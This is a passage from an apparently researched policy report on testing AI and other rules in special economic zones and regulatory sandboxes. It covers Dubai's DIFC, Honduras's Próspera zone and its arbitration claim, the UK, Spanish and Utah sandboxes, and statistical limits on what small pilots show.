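The number of companies in the DIFC more than doubled in the three years to the end of 2025, according to Khaleej Times, even though most foreign firms could by then own a company anywhere in the UAE. Ownership rules were therefore probably not the centre's main attraction. But the new federal tax on profits gave firms another reason to prefer a zone, so the growth can't all be due to the centre's laws and courts either.

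Data protection spread more slowly and less completely. The DIFC passed the Gulf states' first data protection law in 2004, and the federal law came 17 years later. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists the federal law's exceptions, which include government, health and banking data. The DIFC's experience may have helped the federal drafters, but by 2021 they could also draw on the European Union's law, which many other countries had copied. The UAE has since set up a federal AI and Data Authority, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026). The authority could bring Regulation 10 into national policy, though nothing yet shows that it will.

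The DIFC Courts spread differently. The UAE let businesses opt in to them one contract at a time instead of replacing its civil-law courts, which would have meant retraining judges and lawyers and translating a large body of law. A government could do the same with AI contracts, for example by letting businesses anywhere in the country choose a zone's liability rules for deals between themselves. This would produce evidence from outside the zone without a full roll-out, though only from businesses that expected to benefit.

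### Newcomers without a vote

Foreigners make up about 80 per cent of Dubai's population, according to Finance Middle East, and other estimates are higher. They cannot vote, and most need a job to keep their residence permits. A rule can therefore last in Dubai even if most residents dislike it. An elected government that copied the rule would have to defend it to voters.

Tying residence to work would distort a trial of automation in particular. Suppose AI replaces 1,000 call-centre workers in Dubai, and 900 of them lose their residence permits and go home. Unemployment in Dubai rises by at most 100 people, while families and governments in India, Pakistan or the Philippines bear most of the burden. In a country where the displaced workers were citizens, all 1,000 would stay and many would claim benefits. Dubai's results would make automation look far less harmful than it would be in that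 country.

Few other governments could supply the same official support. The DIFC's president, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, is Dubai's first deputy ruler and the UAE's finance minister, so the centre rarely struggles for official attention. One family has ruled Dubai since the nineteenth century, which makes its long-term promises to investors more believable than those of a government that could lose the next election. Another country could copy Dubai's common-law courts, but they might not attract many investors if a new president could abolish them.

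### The war of 2026

Critics could reasonably ask how many residents of a city built on newcomers would stay in a crisis. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at the Gulf states. It fired nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the UAE, which shot down most of them, according to *'No other option'* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf Times.

Dubai's population fell by 61,000, or 1.3 per cent, and then recovered to a record 4.74 million by the end of June, according to *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war* (Christou, 2026). These are net figures that don't distinguish foreigners from citizens, and new arrivals may have replaced many of the people who left. The longer trend is unreliable. SceneNow's *Dubai Population Doubles to Nearly 4 Million in Just 15 Years* (2025) reported just under 4 million residents in August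 2025, but the 2026 figures imply nearly 4.6 million four months later, probably because the authorities had changed how they count.

People with somewhere better to go seem to have been more likely to leave. The German broadcaster DW cites British media estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of Dubai's 240,000 Britons, or 24,000 to 36,000 people, left. That would equal roughly half of the city's net population loss, although Britons were only about a twentieth of its population. The estimates are rough, and some of those people may have been away only briefly, but they fit AFP's account of foreign workers who stayed through layoffs and pay cuts because their prospects at home were worse, including a Syrian woman who said she "had no other option".

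The zones kept attracting companies. The DIFC gained nearly 1,200 in the first half of 2026, though some of them arrived before the war. Three other Dubai free zones had 13 per cent more companies and 24 per cent more workers than in the first half of 2025 (Dubai Media Office, 2026), but about eight months of that growth came before the war. The DIFC published a mid-year count of workers in 2025 but not in 2026, so the war's effect on jobs there is unclear. By September private bankers were reporting new inflows of wealth (Khan, 2026, *UAE still magnet for ultra-wealthy undeterred by disruption*).

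State money helped. Dubai pledged 2.5 billion dirhams (about US$680 million) in support, mostly for sectors such as tourism and retail, according to The Business Times' *Dubai enlists businesses to help secure hub status after Iran war shock* (2026). A poorer host government might have lost more people.

The quick recovery counts against the idea that a population of newcomers disappears at the first serious danger. It isn't evidence that they approve of Dubai's rules, since many stayed for the wages. Individual residents may also come and go while the total stays stable, so selective migration could distort a long trial there.

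## What has Próspera shown?

Próspera is a privately run zone on Roatán, a Honduran island in the Caribbean, and is probably the closest anyone has come to building a charter city. Its developer founded it under a 2013 law on Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). Unlike Dubai, Honduras elects a president every four years, so Honduras wrote its promises to investors into the constitution, a statute and a contract. A later government repealed the statute anyway. The zone has stayed open, and its developer is seeking about US$10.7 billion from the state.

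### The first law and the four judges

In 2011, two years after a coup, the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions" with their own laws and administration. Romer promoted the idea and was to supervise the scheme as chair of a transparency commission, but the commission never legally existed. He withdrew in September 2012, before the scheme had any residents.

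Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges to the law on the regions, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile history of the zones. Four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber found that the regions violated national sovereignty and the form of government, and the full court struck down the law in October 2012. Congress removed those four judges in December. Its stated reason was their ruling against a law to purge the police, but Tercera Información treats the regions as the real motive.

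The next version of the scheme faced a friendlier court. Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013 and passed the ZEDE law eight months later. The Supreme Court upheld the new scheme in 2014, as the developer, Honduras Próspera Inc., points out in its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the full statement of its case against Honduras.

### How the zone works

The ZEDE law gave zones wide freedom over taxes, customs, labour, courts and policing, though Honduran criminal law still applied. The Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP) oversaw the zones, approved their rules and appointed each zone's technical secretary, who heads its administration. CAMP had several foreign members, but no foreign government backed it, although Romer had originally wanted one to. According to Tercera Información, its members were loyal to Juan Orlando Hernández, who became president after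 leading the Congress that removed the judges. An American court later sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

The developer, Honduras Próspera Inc., is a Delaware company led by Erick Brimen. It drew up a plan for the zone in 2017 and applied to CAMP, which certified the zone that December. In 2018 CAMP appointed a technical secretary and approved the charter. The developer therefore helped design the government that would regulate it. Residents elect five of the nine members of the zone's council, and the company chooses the other four. Decisions need six votes, so the company can block anything the elected members want.

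Anyone who wants to live in the zone signs a contract that sets out the rules, and a resident can take the zone to arbitration for breaking them. This comes close to Romer's ideal that people should live only under rules they have accepted. Residents can hold the zone to the contract but, unlike voters, they have little means of changing the rules.

A firm in a regulated industry, such as medicine or finance, chooses which rules to follow. It can adopt the regulations of one of several dozen approved countries, or write its own and ask the zone to accept them. It can also do without detailed regulation and be liable for any harm it causes under the zone's common-law code. It must carry liability insurance whichever option it chooses. Disputes go to private arbitration by default. The Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company, is one of two other claimants in the developer's case against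 Honduras.

An AI company could use this system like any other firm. If it wanted its software to prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval, it could look for an approved country that allows this, propose its own rules, or rely on liability and insurance alone. Compulsory insurance might produce useful evidence, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. But an insurer with no past claims to study is also guessing, and it will usually cap the amount it pays. If the firm can't pay for harm above the cap, the victim bears the loss.

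Letting firms choose their rules makes the effects of those rules hard to compare. Suppose strict rules cut any firm's harmful errors by a third. Careful firms make six errors a year under light rules and four under strict ones, while careless firms make 30 and 20. If the careful firms choose the strict rules and the careless firms choose the light ones, the zone will record four errors per firm under strict rules and 30 under light ones, and the strict rules will appear to prevent 87 per cent of errors. If instead the careless firms choose strict rules to win customers' trust and the careful ones see no need to, the zone will record 20 errors per firm under strict rules and six under light ones, and the strict rules will appear to more than triple errors.

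A zone could avoid this by assigning rules to firms at random, but then firms would lose the freedom that attracted them. The zone could at least record each firm's errors before and after a change of rules. This would work only for firms that had operated for some time and had enough customers for errors to show up.

### Clinics, bitcoin and flats

Próspera is best known for experimental medicine. Minicircle, an American start-up, has offered customers there a gene therapy that US regulators have not approved. The therapy is meant to raise levels of follistatin, a protein that affects muscle growth. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced in 2023 that he had taken it.

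A clinic of this kind shows that a company will operate under Próspera's medical rules and that some foreigners will fly in for treatment. Researchers would have to follow the patients for years after they return home, and compare them with similar people who were not treated, to learn whether the treatment left them better or worse off. The patients are also unusual, because someone rich and healthy who pays for more muscle may accept risks that a typical Honduran hospital patient would refuse.

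A larger company has since shown interest. In July 2026 the developer agreed to collaborate on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German firm Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026), published the same day, called the collaboration an intention, so the agreement is better evidence of interest than of money spent.

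The zone accepted bitcoin as legal tender in 2022 and has its own financial regulator, the Roatán Financial Services Authority. The regulator's director, Chirag Shah, is a witness for the developer in its case against Honduras. This makes him poorly placed to judge the developer's experiment, although he may well know the facts best.

Much of the rest of Próspera's activity involves property. The Honduras Próspera Inc. memorial describes the purchase of luxury facilities on Roatán in 2021 and 2022 and the marketing of flats in a development called Duna Residences. It also describes several plans, including an international financial centre and a hub for manufacturers that want to be closer to American customers. The developer decided in 2018 to add a second site, Port Satuyé, at La Ceiba on the mainland.

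The company has reported more than US$100 million in total investment, which is large for a village on Roatán but small for a city. Counts of registered residents are less informative, because people can register as e-residents without living in the zone.

Próspera intends to promote data centres, among other projects, according to *Próspera*, an editorial by Pineda (2026) for the Honduran station Radio Progreso. Data centres would give the zone a direct part in the AI economy. But a data centre mainly tests whether a place can offer land, electricity and attractive taxes. It would produce little evidence about who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes, even if thousands of agents were running inside it.

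### A repeal that left the zone open

Xiomara Castro won the presidential election of November 2021 after promising to abolish the ZEDEs. In April 2022 Congress passed one decree repealing the ZEDE law and another meant to remove the zones from the constitution. The constitutional change required a second vote in a later session, and Congress never completed the process, so the zones kept their constitutional basis. Honduras Próspera Inc. complains that the government refused to say whether it would respect the company's remaining rights.

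In September 2024, a majority of the Supreme Court declared both the 2013 constitutional amendment and the ZEDE law unconstitutional from the day they were adopted (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). The Honduran constitution protects some of its articles from any change, so an amendment can itself be unconstitutional. The court found that the ZEDEs violated protected articles on territory, justice and economic planning.

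Between 2012 and 2024 the court ruled against special regions, then in favour of them, then against them again. Honduras Próspera Inc. says Castro's government "stacked" the court that ruled in 2024. Tercera Información makes a similar complaint about 2012, when Congress removed the judges who opposed it. Both complaints have some merit. Neither investors nor opponents therefore have much reason to treat a ruling as final.

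The government did not close Próspera even then. The company acknowledges in its memorial that Honduras "stops short of forcing" it to cease operating. In February 2026, Próspera ZEDE appointed an assistant to the zone's manager in a document that still described Próspera as a zone of the Republic of Honduras (Próspera ZEDE, 2026).

This half-closed state makes much of the evidence from Próspera hard to interpret. The company says the government's actions hurt its fundraising and kept investors away. If so, slow growth after April 2022 is weak evidence against Próspera's rules. Nor do the firms that came after that date tell us much in the rules' favor, because they were willing to operate under a repealed law and may differ from ordinary businesses in many other ways. The best period for judging the zone is before the repeal, but by then it had been open for only about two years, mostly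 during the pandemic.

### The fight over fifty years

The developer and two related companies filed an arbitration claim against Honduras on 20 December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. They brought it under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, and sought nearly US$10.8 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual economic output. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) still put the claim at US$10.7 billion in June 2026.

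The central dispute is over how long Honduras promised to keep the rules unchanged. Deloitte explains in a legal alert that the ZEDE law let each zone's technical secretary sign stability agreements with investors, which guaranteed a transition of at least ten years after any repeal. Próspera's agreement dates from 9 March 2021, according to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). The parties amended it on 18 November 2021, ten days before the election that Castro won.

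The 50-year figure comes partly from a treaty with Kuwait, in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of legal stability. The trade agreement with the United States has a most-favoured-nation clause, which obliges Honduras to treat American investors at least as well as those from other countries. Honduras Próspera Inc. argues that this clause entitles it to the same 50 years. It also argues that the ZEDE law, the stability agreement and the government's marketing to investors led it to expect 50 years.

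The company has a fair grievance. Honduras advertised the zones abroad, invited Brimen and his co-founder to invest, certified the zone and signed a contract. A state that can do all this and then declare that the law was never valid will find it hard to attract investors who have to build before they earn anything. According to the memorial, the plan would have created jobs for Hondurans, and the people who would have held those jobs lost out too.

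But the risk was visible from the start. The Supreme Court had struck down a very similar law in 2012, and by the time the company amended its agreement, abolishing the zones was an election promise. The official who could sign a stability agreement for the state was the head of the zone's own administration, so the next government had some reason to feel it had made no promise. Radio América's undated report *Gobierno y ZEDE Próspera acuerdan diálogo este mediodía* quotes a minister in the Castro government as saying that investors were welcome if they respected Honduran sovereignty and the constitution. He offered to talk without conditions and refused to sign a confidentiality agreement.

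The company wants its rights restored or, failing that, compensation. Its experts calculate the compensation with an "income approach", which values a business by the profits it would have made. They compare what happened with what would have happened if Honduras had kept its promises and the company had carried out its financial plan. This is an odd way to value an experiment, because the zone was meant partly to test whether the plan would succeed. Under this method, a government may also have to pay more to end a zone if the zone's forecasts were more optimistic.

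The tribunal has not yet ruled on the merits. On 26 February 2025, it rejected Honduras's objection that the companies should have gone to Honduran courts first. The tribunal accepted that a Honduran law of 1988 required this. But the trade agreement requires investors to give up local proceedings before they start an arbitration, and the tribunal held that Honduras could not insist on both. It added that going to court would have been pointless, because the Supreme Court had since upheld the repeal. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* questions part of this reasoning, since an investor could use the local courts for a while and then withdraw.

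The timetable may matter as much as the legal reasoning to a government that wants to run an experiment. This first ruling came more than two years after the filing, and the companies submitted their full case only in October 2025. Honduras has spent years without knowing whether ending its experiment will cost nothing or billions.

### Neighbours who signed nothing

Crawfish Rock is a small fishing village beside the zone, and most of its people are English-speaking descendants of Black Caribbean islanders. Village leaders have said that the developer presented itself as an ordinary property business, and that they learned only later it was creating a jurisdiction with its own laws. They feared losing their homes because the ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate land for a zone. The developer has promised never to accept expropriated land. In its memorial, the developer says that neighbouring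 communities supported the project in 2018 and 2019 and that it invested in their development.

Both accounts could be partly true. Villagers may have welcomed a nearby employer without agreeing to a new government next door. A promise not to accept expropriated land also protects people less than a law that forbids the expropriation, particularly those who have no contract with the company and so may be unable to enforce the promise.

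Neither the village nor the rest of Honduras voted on the zone. The ZEDE law required a referendum in densely populated areas but exempted sparsely populated ones. Próspera's residents chose its rules, as Romer had wanted, but the site, though empty, has neighbours who share its roads, water supply and coastline. The option to leave is not much use to them, because they would have to give up homes their families have had for generations to avoid a change they did not ask for.

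Pineda raises a similar objection to the mainland site at Satuyé, which the editorial describes as Indigenous territory. Pineda accuses Próspera of planning investments there without consulting the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people of the Caribbean coast, and warns that new tourist, residential and industrial districts will compete for scarce water and electricity. More broadly, Pineda argues on grounds of sovereignty that private companies should not have courts and powers that rival those of the state.

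The villagers' objection concerns people outside Próspera's contracts, who would not be counted in a survey of satisfied residents. Advocates could reply that Honduras has granted enclaves to foreign companies before, and that the contracts give Próspera's residents clearer rights than most Hondurans enjoy. Both points may be true, but they don't answer the villagers' objection.

### Recognition in July, a criminal complaint in September

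Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the ZEDEs, became president in January 2026 and tried to repair relations with investors. Honduras had left ICSID in August 2024, but the Próspera case continued because the companies had filed it earlier. On 17 July 2026 the foreign ministry announced that Honduras had formalised its return, according to ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026). Membership took effect on 16 August. In El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026), the head of the central bank said membership would help the country "to have clear rules".

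Also on 17 July, according to Pineda, the economic development minister signed an agreement with Próspera's technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, recognising the zone as a go-between with international investors. The editorial concludes that Próspera will now represent the country in economic matters. This seems an exaggeration, since bringing in investors is a much smaller role than governing territory. But the editorial reasonably asks why the government would sign an agreement with a body whose legal basis the Supreme Court had declared void.

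The state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, soon took the opposite view. After Próspera announced in September that it had appointed its own civil prosecutor, he objected that the appointment did not fit Honduran law. He said his office had been considering talks but was now looking at other legal options (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). The National Anti-Corruption Council, a civil society body, called for negotiations to settle what the zones could still do.

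By 21 September Aspra's office had filed a criminal complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero's *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (2026). The next day Próspera proposed talks with the state attorney and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The state attorney's office also represents Honduras in the ICSID case, so any settlement would probably have to cover both disputes. Popular movements were campaigning against the zones again in October, and the Radio Progreso editorial of 27 November called for productive investment instead of "private enclaves".

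### What it costs to be able to stop

A government can end a bad trial cheaply only if it has promised investors very little, but then investors may not come. If it promises them everything, the trial becomes permanent. A hypothetical example shows that there is some room between these extremes.

Suppose a company can spend US$100 million on a zone that will then earn it US$15 million at the end of each year. It wants a return of 5 per cent a year, and it thinks that each year there is a 15 per cent chance that the government will repeal the zone's rules. If P is the value, on the day of repeal, of whatever the government has promised in that event, then in millions of dollars

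value of the investment = (15 + 0.15 × P) ÷ (0.05 + 0.15)

With no promise, P is zero and the investment is worth US$75 million. It would cost the company US$100 million, so the company does not invest.

If the zone's rules turn out to do US$12 million of net harm to the public each year, leaving them in place for ever costs the public US$240 million, discounted at the same 5 per cent. The table compares five promises the government could have made.

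| Promise to the investor after a repeal | Value of the investment at the start | Cost to the public of repealing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | US$75 million | Nothing |
| A refund of the money spent | US$150 million | US$100 million |
| Ten more years under the old rules | US$162 million | US$93 million |
| Fifty more years under the old rules | US$280 million | US$219 million |
| Payment of all lost profits | US$300 million | US$300 million |

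The last four promises would all persuade the company to invest. With a refund or a ten-year transition, the government still has a good reason to end the harmful rules, because either costs less than half as much as keeping them. A fifty-year transition saves the public very little. If the government has to pay for all the lost profits, it is better off keeping the harmful rules.

The ten-year transition in the ZEDE law might have been enough for a company like this one, without the extra forty years. Investors in a country as risky as Honduras usually want a return of much more than 5 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, the first ten years account for about three-quarters of the value of fifty years of steady profits. The last forty years therefore add little to what an investor would pay, but they can greatly increase what a future government owes.

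A city developer could object that a ten-year transition might cover only its losses, because it builds roads and pipes first and makes most of its money when land prices rise, perhaps twenty years later. A refund would suit it better, but a poor state may not have the cash, and the developer would have an incentive to overstate its spending. The developer would also have less reason to win over its neighbours if it knew that a hostile government would have to repay it.

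A government could also guarantee some rules for longer than others. Investors in buildings mostly need secure property rights, a predictable tax rate and a court they trust, which a government could guarantee for decades. It could keep the right to change rules on gene therapy or AI at short notice, and owe compensation only for equipment the change made useless. Próspera's developer sought a single long guarantee for the whole legal framework, which made it hard to stop one part of the experiment without a dispute over the rest.

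That right is especially valuable for AI rules. Próspera's stability agreement dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and 50 years of protection would last until about 2071. No official in 2021 could have known which rules for AI agents would be sensible even five years later. A long guarantee would prevent the zone's host from correcting those rules as evidence came in.

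## What have regulatory sandboxes taught regulators about AI?

A regulatory sandbox avoids most of the problems Honduras had, because the regulator promises the firm little and the test has an end date. It is also a much smaller experiment, usually covering one product from one firm.

### One test from application to exit

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, advisers and other financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Six years later, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 57 countries with one.

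Suppose a start-up has built an AI that advises people on how to invest their savings. It sends the FCA a testing plan and tries to show that it meets five criteria. Its business must fall within the FCA's remit, its product must be genuinely new and likely to benefit consumers, and it must be ready to test the product. It must also need the sandbox. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, it counts against an applicant to have a large compliance team, an FCA supervisor who could answer its question, or a product that easily fits the existing rules.

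If the application passes a first check, a panel of senior FCA staff considers it, usually within 8 to 12 weeks, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. The firm and the FCA then agree which of five tools the test needs.

| Tool | What the firm gets | What happens to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Informal steer | An early view of how the FCA might regard the product | Nothing |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's reading of how its rules apply to this firm | Nothing |
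| Restricted authorisation | Permission to do only what the test requires | The firm still needs a licence, but a narrower one |
| Waiver | Release from a particular FCA rule | The FCA relaxes that rule for this firm |
| No-enforcement letter | A promise not to punish the firm if it keeps to the plan | The rule stays, and customers can still claim compensation |

The FCA can waive its own rules but not an Act of Parliament, and it tells applicants that the sandbox does not exempt them from regulation. Most participants therefore get advice and a narrow licence rather than a different set of rules.

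Tests are short and limited to a small number of customers, and each firm has a case manager, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*. The AI adviser might serve 500 people for six months, with a qualified human checking each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The firm would also need a plan to protect those customers if the test closed early. The firm reports to the FCA during the test and at the end, then applies for a full licence, changes the product or gives up.

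The FCA seems to turn most applicants away. The ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* reports over 630 applications since the sandbox began accepting them all year round, and 31 firms in recent cohorts, though the two figures may not cover the same period. The FCA's "Supercharged Sandbox", set up with the chip company Nvidia, helps firms build products by giving them computing power and data for AI experiments, but it doesn't test a rule.

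### Why fundraising is weak evidence about a rule

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) measured whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA admitted firms in batches, so the study compared firms that had already entered with those that would enter later. A comparison with firms that never entered would have been misleading, because the FCA picks promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway. The study used difference-in-differences, as Alder and colleagues did for Chinese cities. This method controls for lasting advantages, such as an experienced founder, and for investment booms that help every firm at once.

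Firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any in a given quarter rose by 50 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. Participants were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. The sandbox may not explain all of the extra funding, because firms enter when they are ready to test a product and might have looked for investors then anyway.

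Hellmann and colleagues found positive spillovers to the rest of the industry, which suggests that the extra money did not come at the expense of other start-ups. The sandbox was therefore probably good for British financial technology.

That doesn't mean any rule was good. A company's expected profits can rise because its product is better or because somebody else bears its costs. Suppose a sandbox lets a lender's AI approve loans without the usual check that borrowers can afford them. The lender earns an extra £2 million a year, while borrowers lose £3 million. Investors would have good reason to fund the lender, but the regulator would be wrong to extend the exemption to the whole industry. The fundraising study also can't link the money to any particular rule, because different firms used different tools.

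### Europe's duty and Spain's eleven systems

Article 57 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. A year before that deadline, only Spain had one running and sixteen countries had announced no plans, according to European Parliament research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days before the deadline and moved it to 2 August 2027. The law also lets the European Commission's AI Office run a sandbox for the whole EU, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

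Sandboxes under Article 57 of the EU AI Act mostly help firms comply with the Act. If a firm follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaches during the test, but the firm must still compensate anyone it harms. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, infers that the main participants should be high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, because the Act imposes its heaviest duties on them. The sandboxes can therefore show whether firms can meet rules that legislators have already chosen, but they provide little evidence about whether different rules would be better.

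Spain's sandbox ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Officials chose 12 high-risk systems from 44 applications, covering essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. The companies got training and advice, adapted their systems, and then went through a simulated version of the checks the AI Act will require. The tests covered record-keeping, human oversight, robustness, error rates and bias between demographic groups, according to *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

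Eleven systems completed Spain's sandbox. The main published result is a set of 16 non-binding guides, which AESIA released six months before the sandbox closed. Two are introductions, thirteen cover technical requirements and one is a checklist. Neither AESIA's announcement nor *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, gives the systems' error rates or names a requirement that firms struggled to meet. Other companies can therefore learn how Spanish officials interpret the Act, but they can't tell how well any of the systems performed.

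No rule on AI changed as a result. In May 2026 the Spanish government approved a bill that would change how Spain runs its sandboxes, by allowing more of them and requiring authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part.

The new EU deadlines leave other EU countries little time to learn from their own sandboxes. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), most high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027. That is four months after the last date for opening a national sandbox, and Spain's sandbox took fourteen months.

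### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's sandbox goes further than Spain's because it can set a law aside. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which signs "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual companies. An agreement can permit a use of AI that state law might otherwise forbid, reduce fines, or give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty.

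The office's early agreements were with ElizaChat, whose app supports teenagers' mental health, and Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. ElizaChat got 30 days to fix the problem if its app provided therapy that requires a licence. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the state had medical pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The office was also considering about 40 new proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical licensing board.

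Doctronic's pilot has produced the most evidence. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask its AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, for $4. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. The agreement lasts 12 months and sets out three phases. In the first, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. In the second, they check the next 1,000 soon after the prescriptions go out. In the third, they check only a random sample.

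The state published results for the first five months, when doctors were still checking everything. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to look at the 72 recommendations accepted about 66 and wanted more information on the others. A second doctor accepted about four of those, which left roughly two that neither doctor would approve on the information the AI had gathered. The AI was also cautious, and doctors considered about nine of the 28 referrals unnecessary.

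Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 per cent agreement with doctors. That figure is the share of recommendations that at least one of two doctors accepted; the first doctor alone accepted 91 per cent. The second doctor seems to have reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the agreement rate. But the second doctor often disagreed with the first, so some of the disagreement with the AI reflects differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI.

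Journalists at the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures from Doctronic's reports to the state. Citing their work, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service received 2,317 requests between January and September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

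Nobody yet knows whether Utah's Doctronic pilot has made patients better off. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had left most measures of benefit for later phases. A useful measure would be whether Doctronic's patients run out of medicine less often than similar patients who go to a doctor.

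Many doctors objected to the pilot from the start. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news, and 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend it. State officials refused. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot met the normal standard of care. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would come after it.

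The office changed the pilot by removing one drug from the list, arranging outside checks of the data and having the company clarify its terms on liability. But it can waive only state law. The federal Food and Drug Administration may also have authority over Doctronic's software, and the company would not say whether it had asked for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

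Utah's law on prescribing has not changed either. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that the office published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. Under the bill, AI that acts before a clinician has reviewed the individual case could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and checking a sample of cases would not count as review. Doctronic's second and third phases would therefore stay inside the sandbox. Anyone who controls such a system, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice as a healthcare provider can, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

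Keeping the system in the sandbox is sensible because it has completed fewer than 600 renewals. The liability rule may also be sensible, but the pilot didn't test it, since no malpractice claim over a Doctronic renewal appears to have reached a court.

### Schemes elsewhere

South Korea has a clearer example of a test that led to a change in the law. Its traffic rules used to treat delivery robots as vehicles, which kept them off pavements. From 2019 the government's sandbox let companies run them in selected places, at first with a person walking alongside. In 2023 the country changed its laws so that robots with a safety certificate and insurance could use pavements as pedestrians do. By then officials had about four years of relevant evidence from robots operating among pedestrians.

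Britain is extending its sandboxes beyond finance with the AI Growth Lab, where firms can test tools with regulators alongside them. The lab is separate from the country's AI Growth Zones, which are for data centres. The government announced the lab's launch in June 2026, with legal services as an early sector, according to Howard Kennedy's *The UK's AI Growth Lab*. In March a minister had told the House of Lords that the government intended to introduce legislation for the lab, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*. The lab does not seem to have published any results yet.

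A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a state agency admit companies to an AI sandbox for up to 36 months. Participants must report every quarter, but no findings appear to be public. The proposed federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. After ten years, a waiver is hardly a test any more, because the company will have built its business around it and officials who want to end it will face some of the same resistance as a government trying to close a zone.

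### Hand-picked firms and private results

Officials choose a sandbox's participants one by one, so a selection effect is almost certain. Firms also need staff to spare for the paperwork. Nico de Luis, who runs a Spanish recruitment start-up that applied to Spain's sandbox, told the news site Sifted that with some financial support the firm could hire another person to handle it. Companies choose their regulators too. A co-founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company picked Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox".

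A company that volunteers for monthly reporting in a sandbox may be more careful than companies that later sell similar products. This does little harm if the regulator is deciding only whether to license that one company, but it becomes a problem when a legislature uses the sandbox result to open the market to everyone.

Small samples are harder to excuse, because they can't rule out rare harms. If a product causes no serious harm in n independent uses, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Even after 600 renewals without a serious injury, the rate could be as high as one in 200. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, Utah would need 30,000 renewals without a serious injury, which would take nearly forty years at the pilot's pace so far. And as long as doctors check every renewal in advance, a clean record can show only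 that the AI and the doctor are safe together.

A test has to start small because nobody knows whether the product is safe, and Utah's phases are a reasonable way to increase the numbers gradually. But even if 1,250 checked renewals per group of medicines showed no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in 400. The third phase would therefore need enough random checks to catch rare errors.

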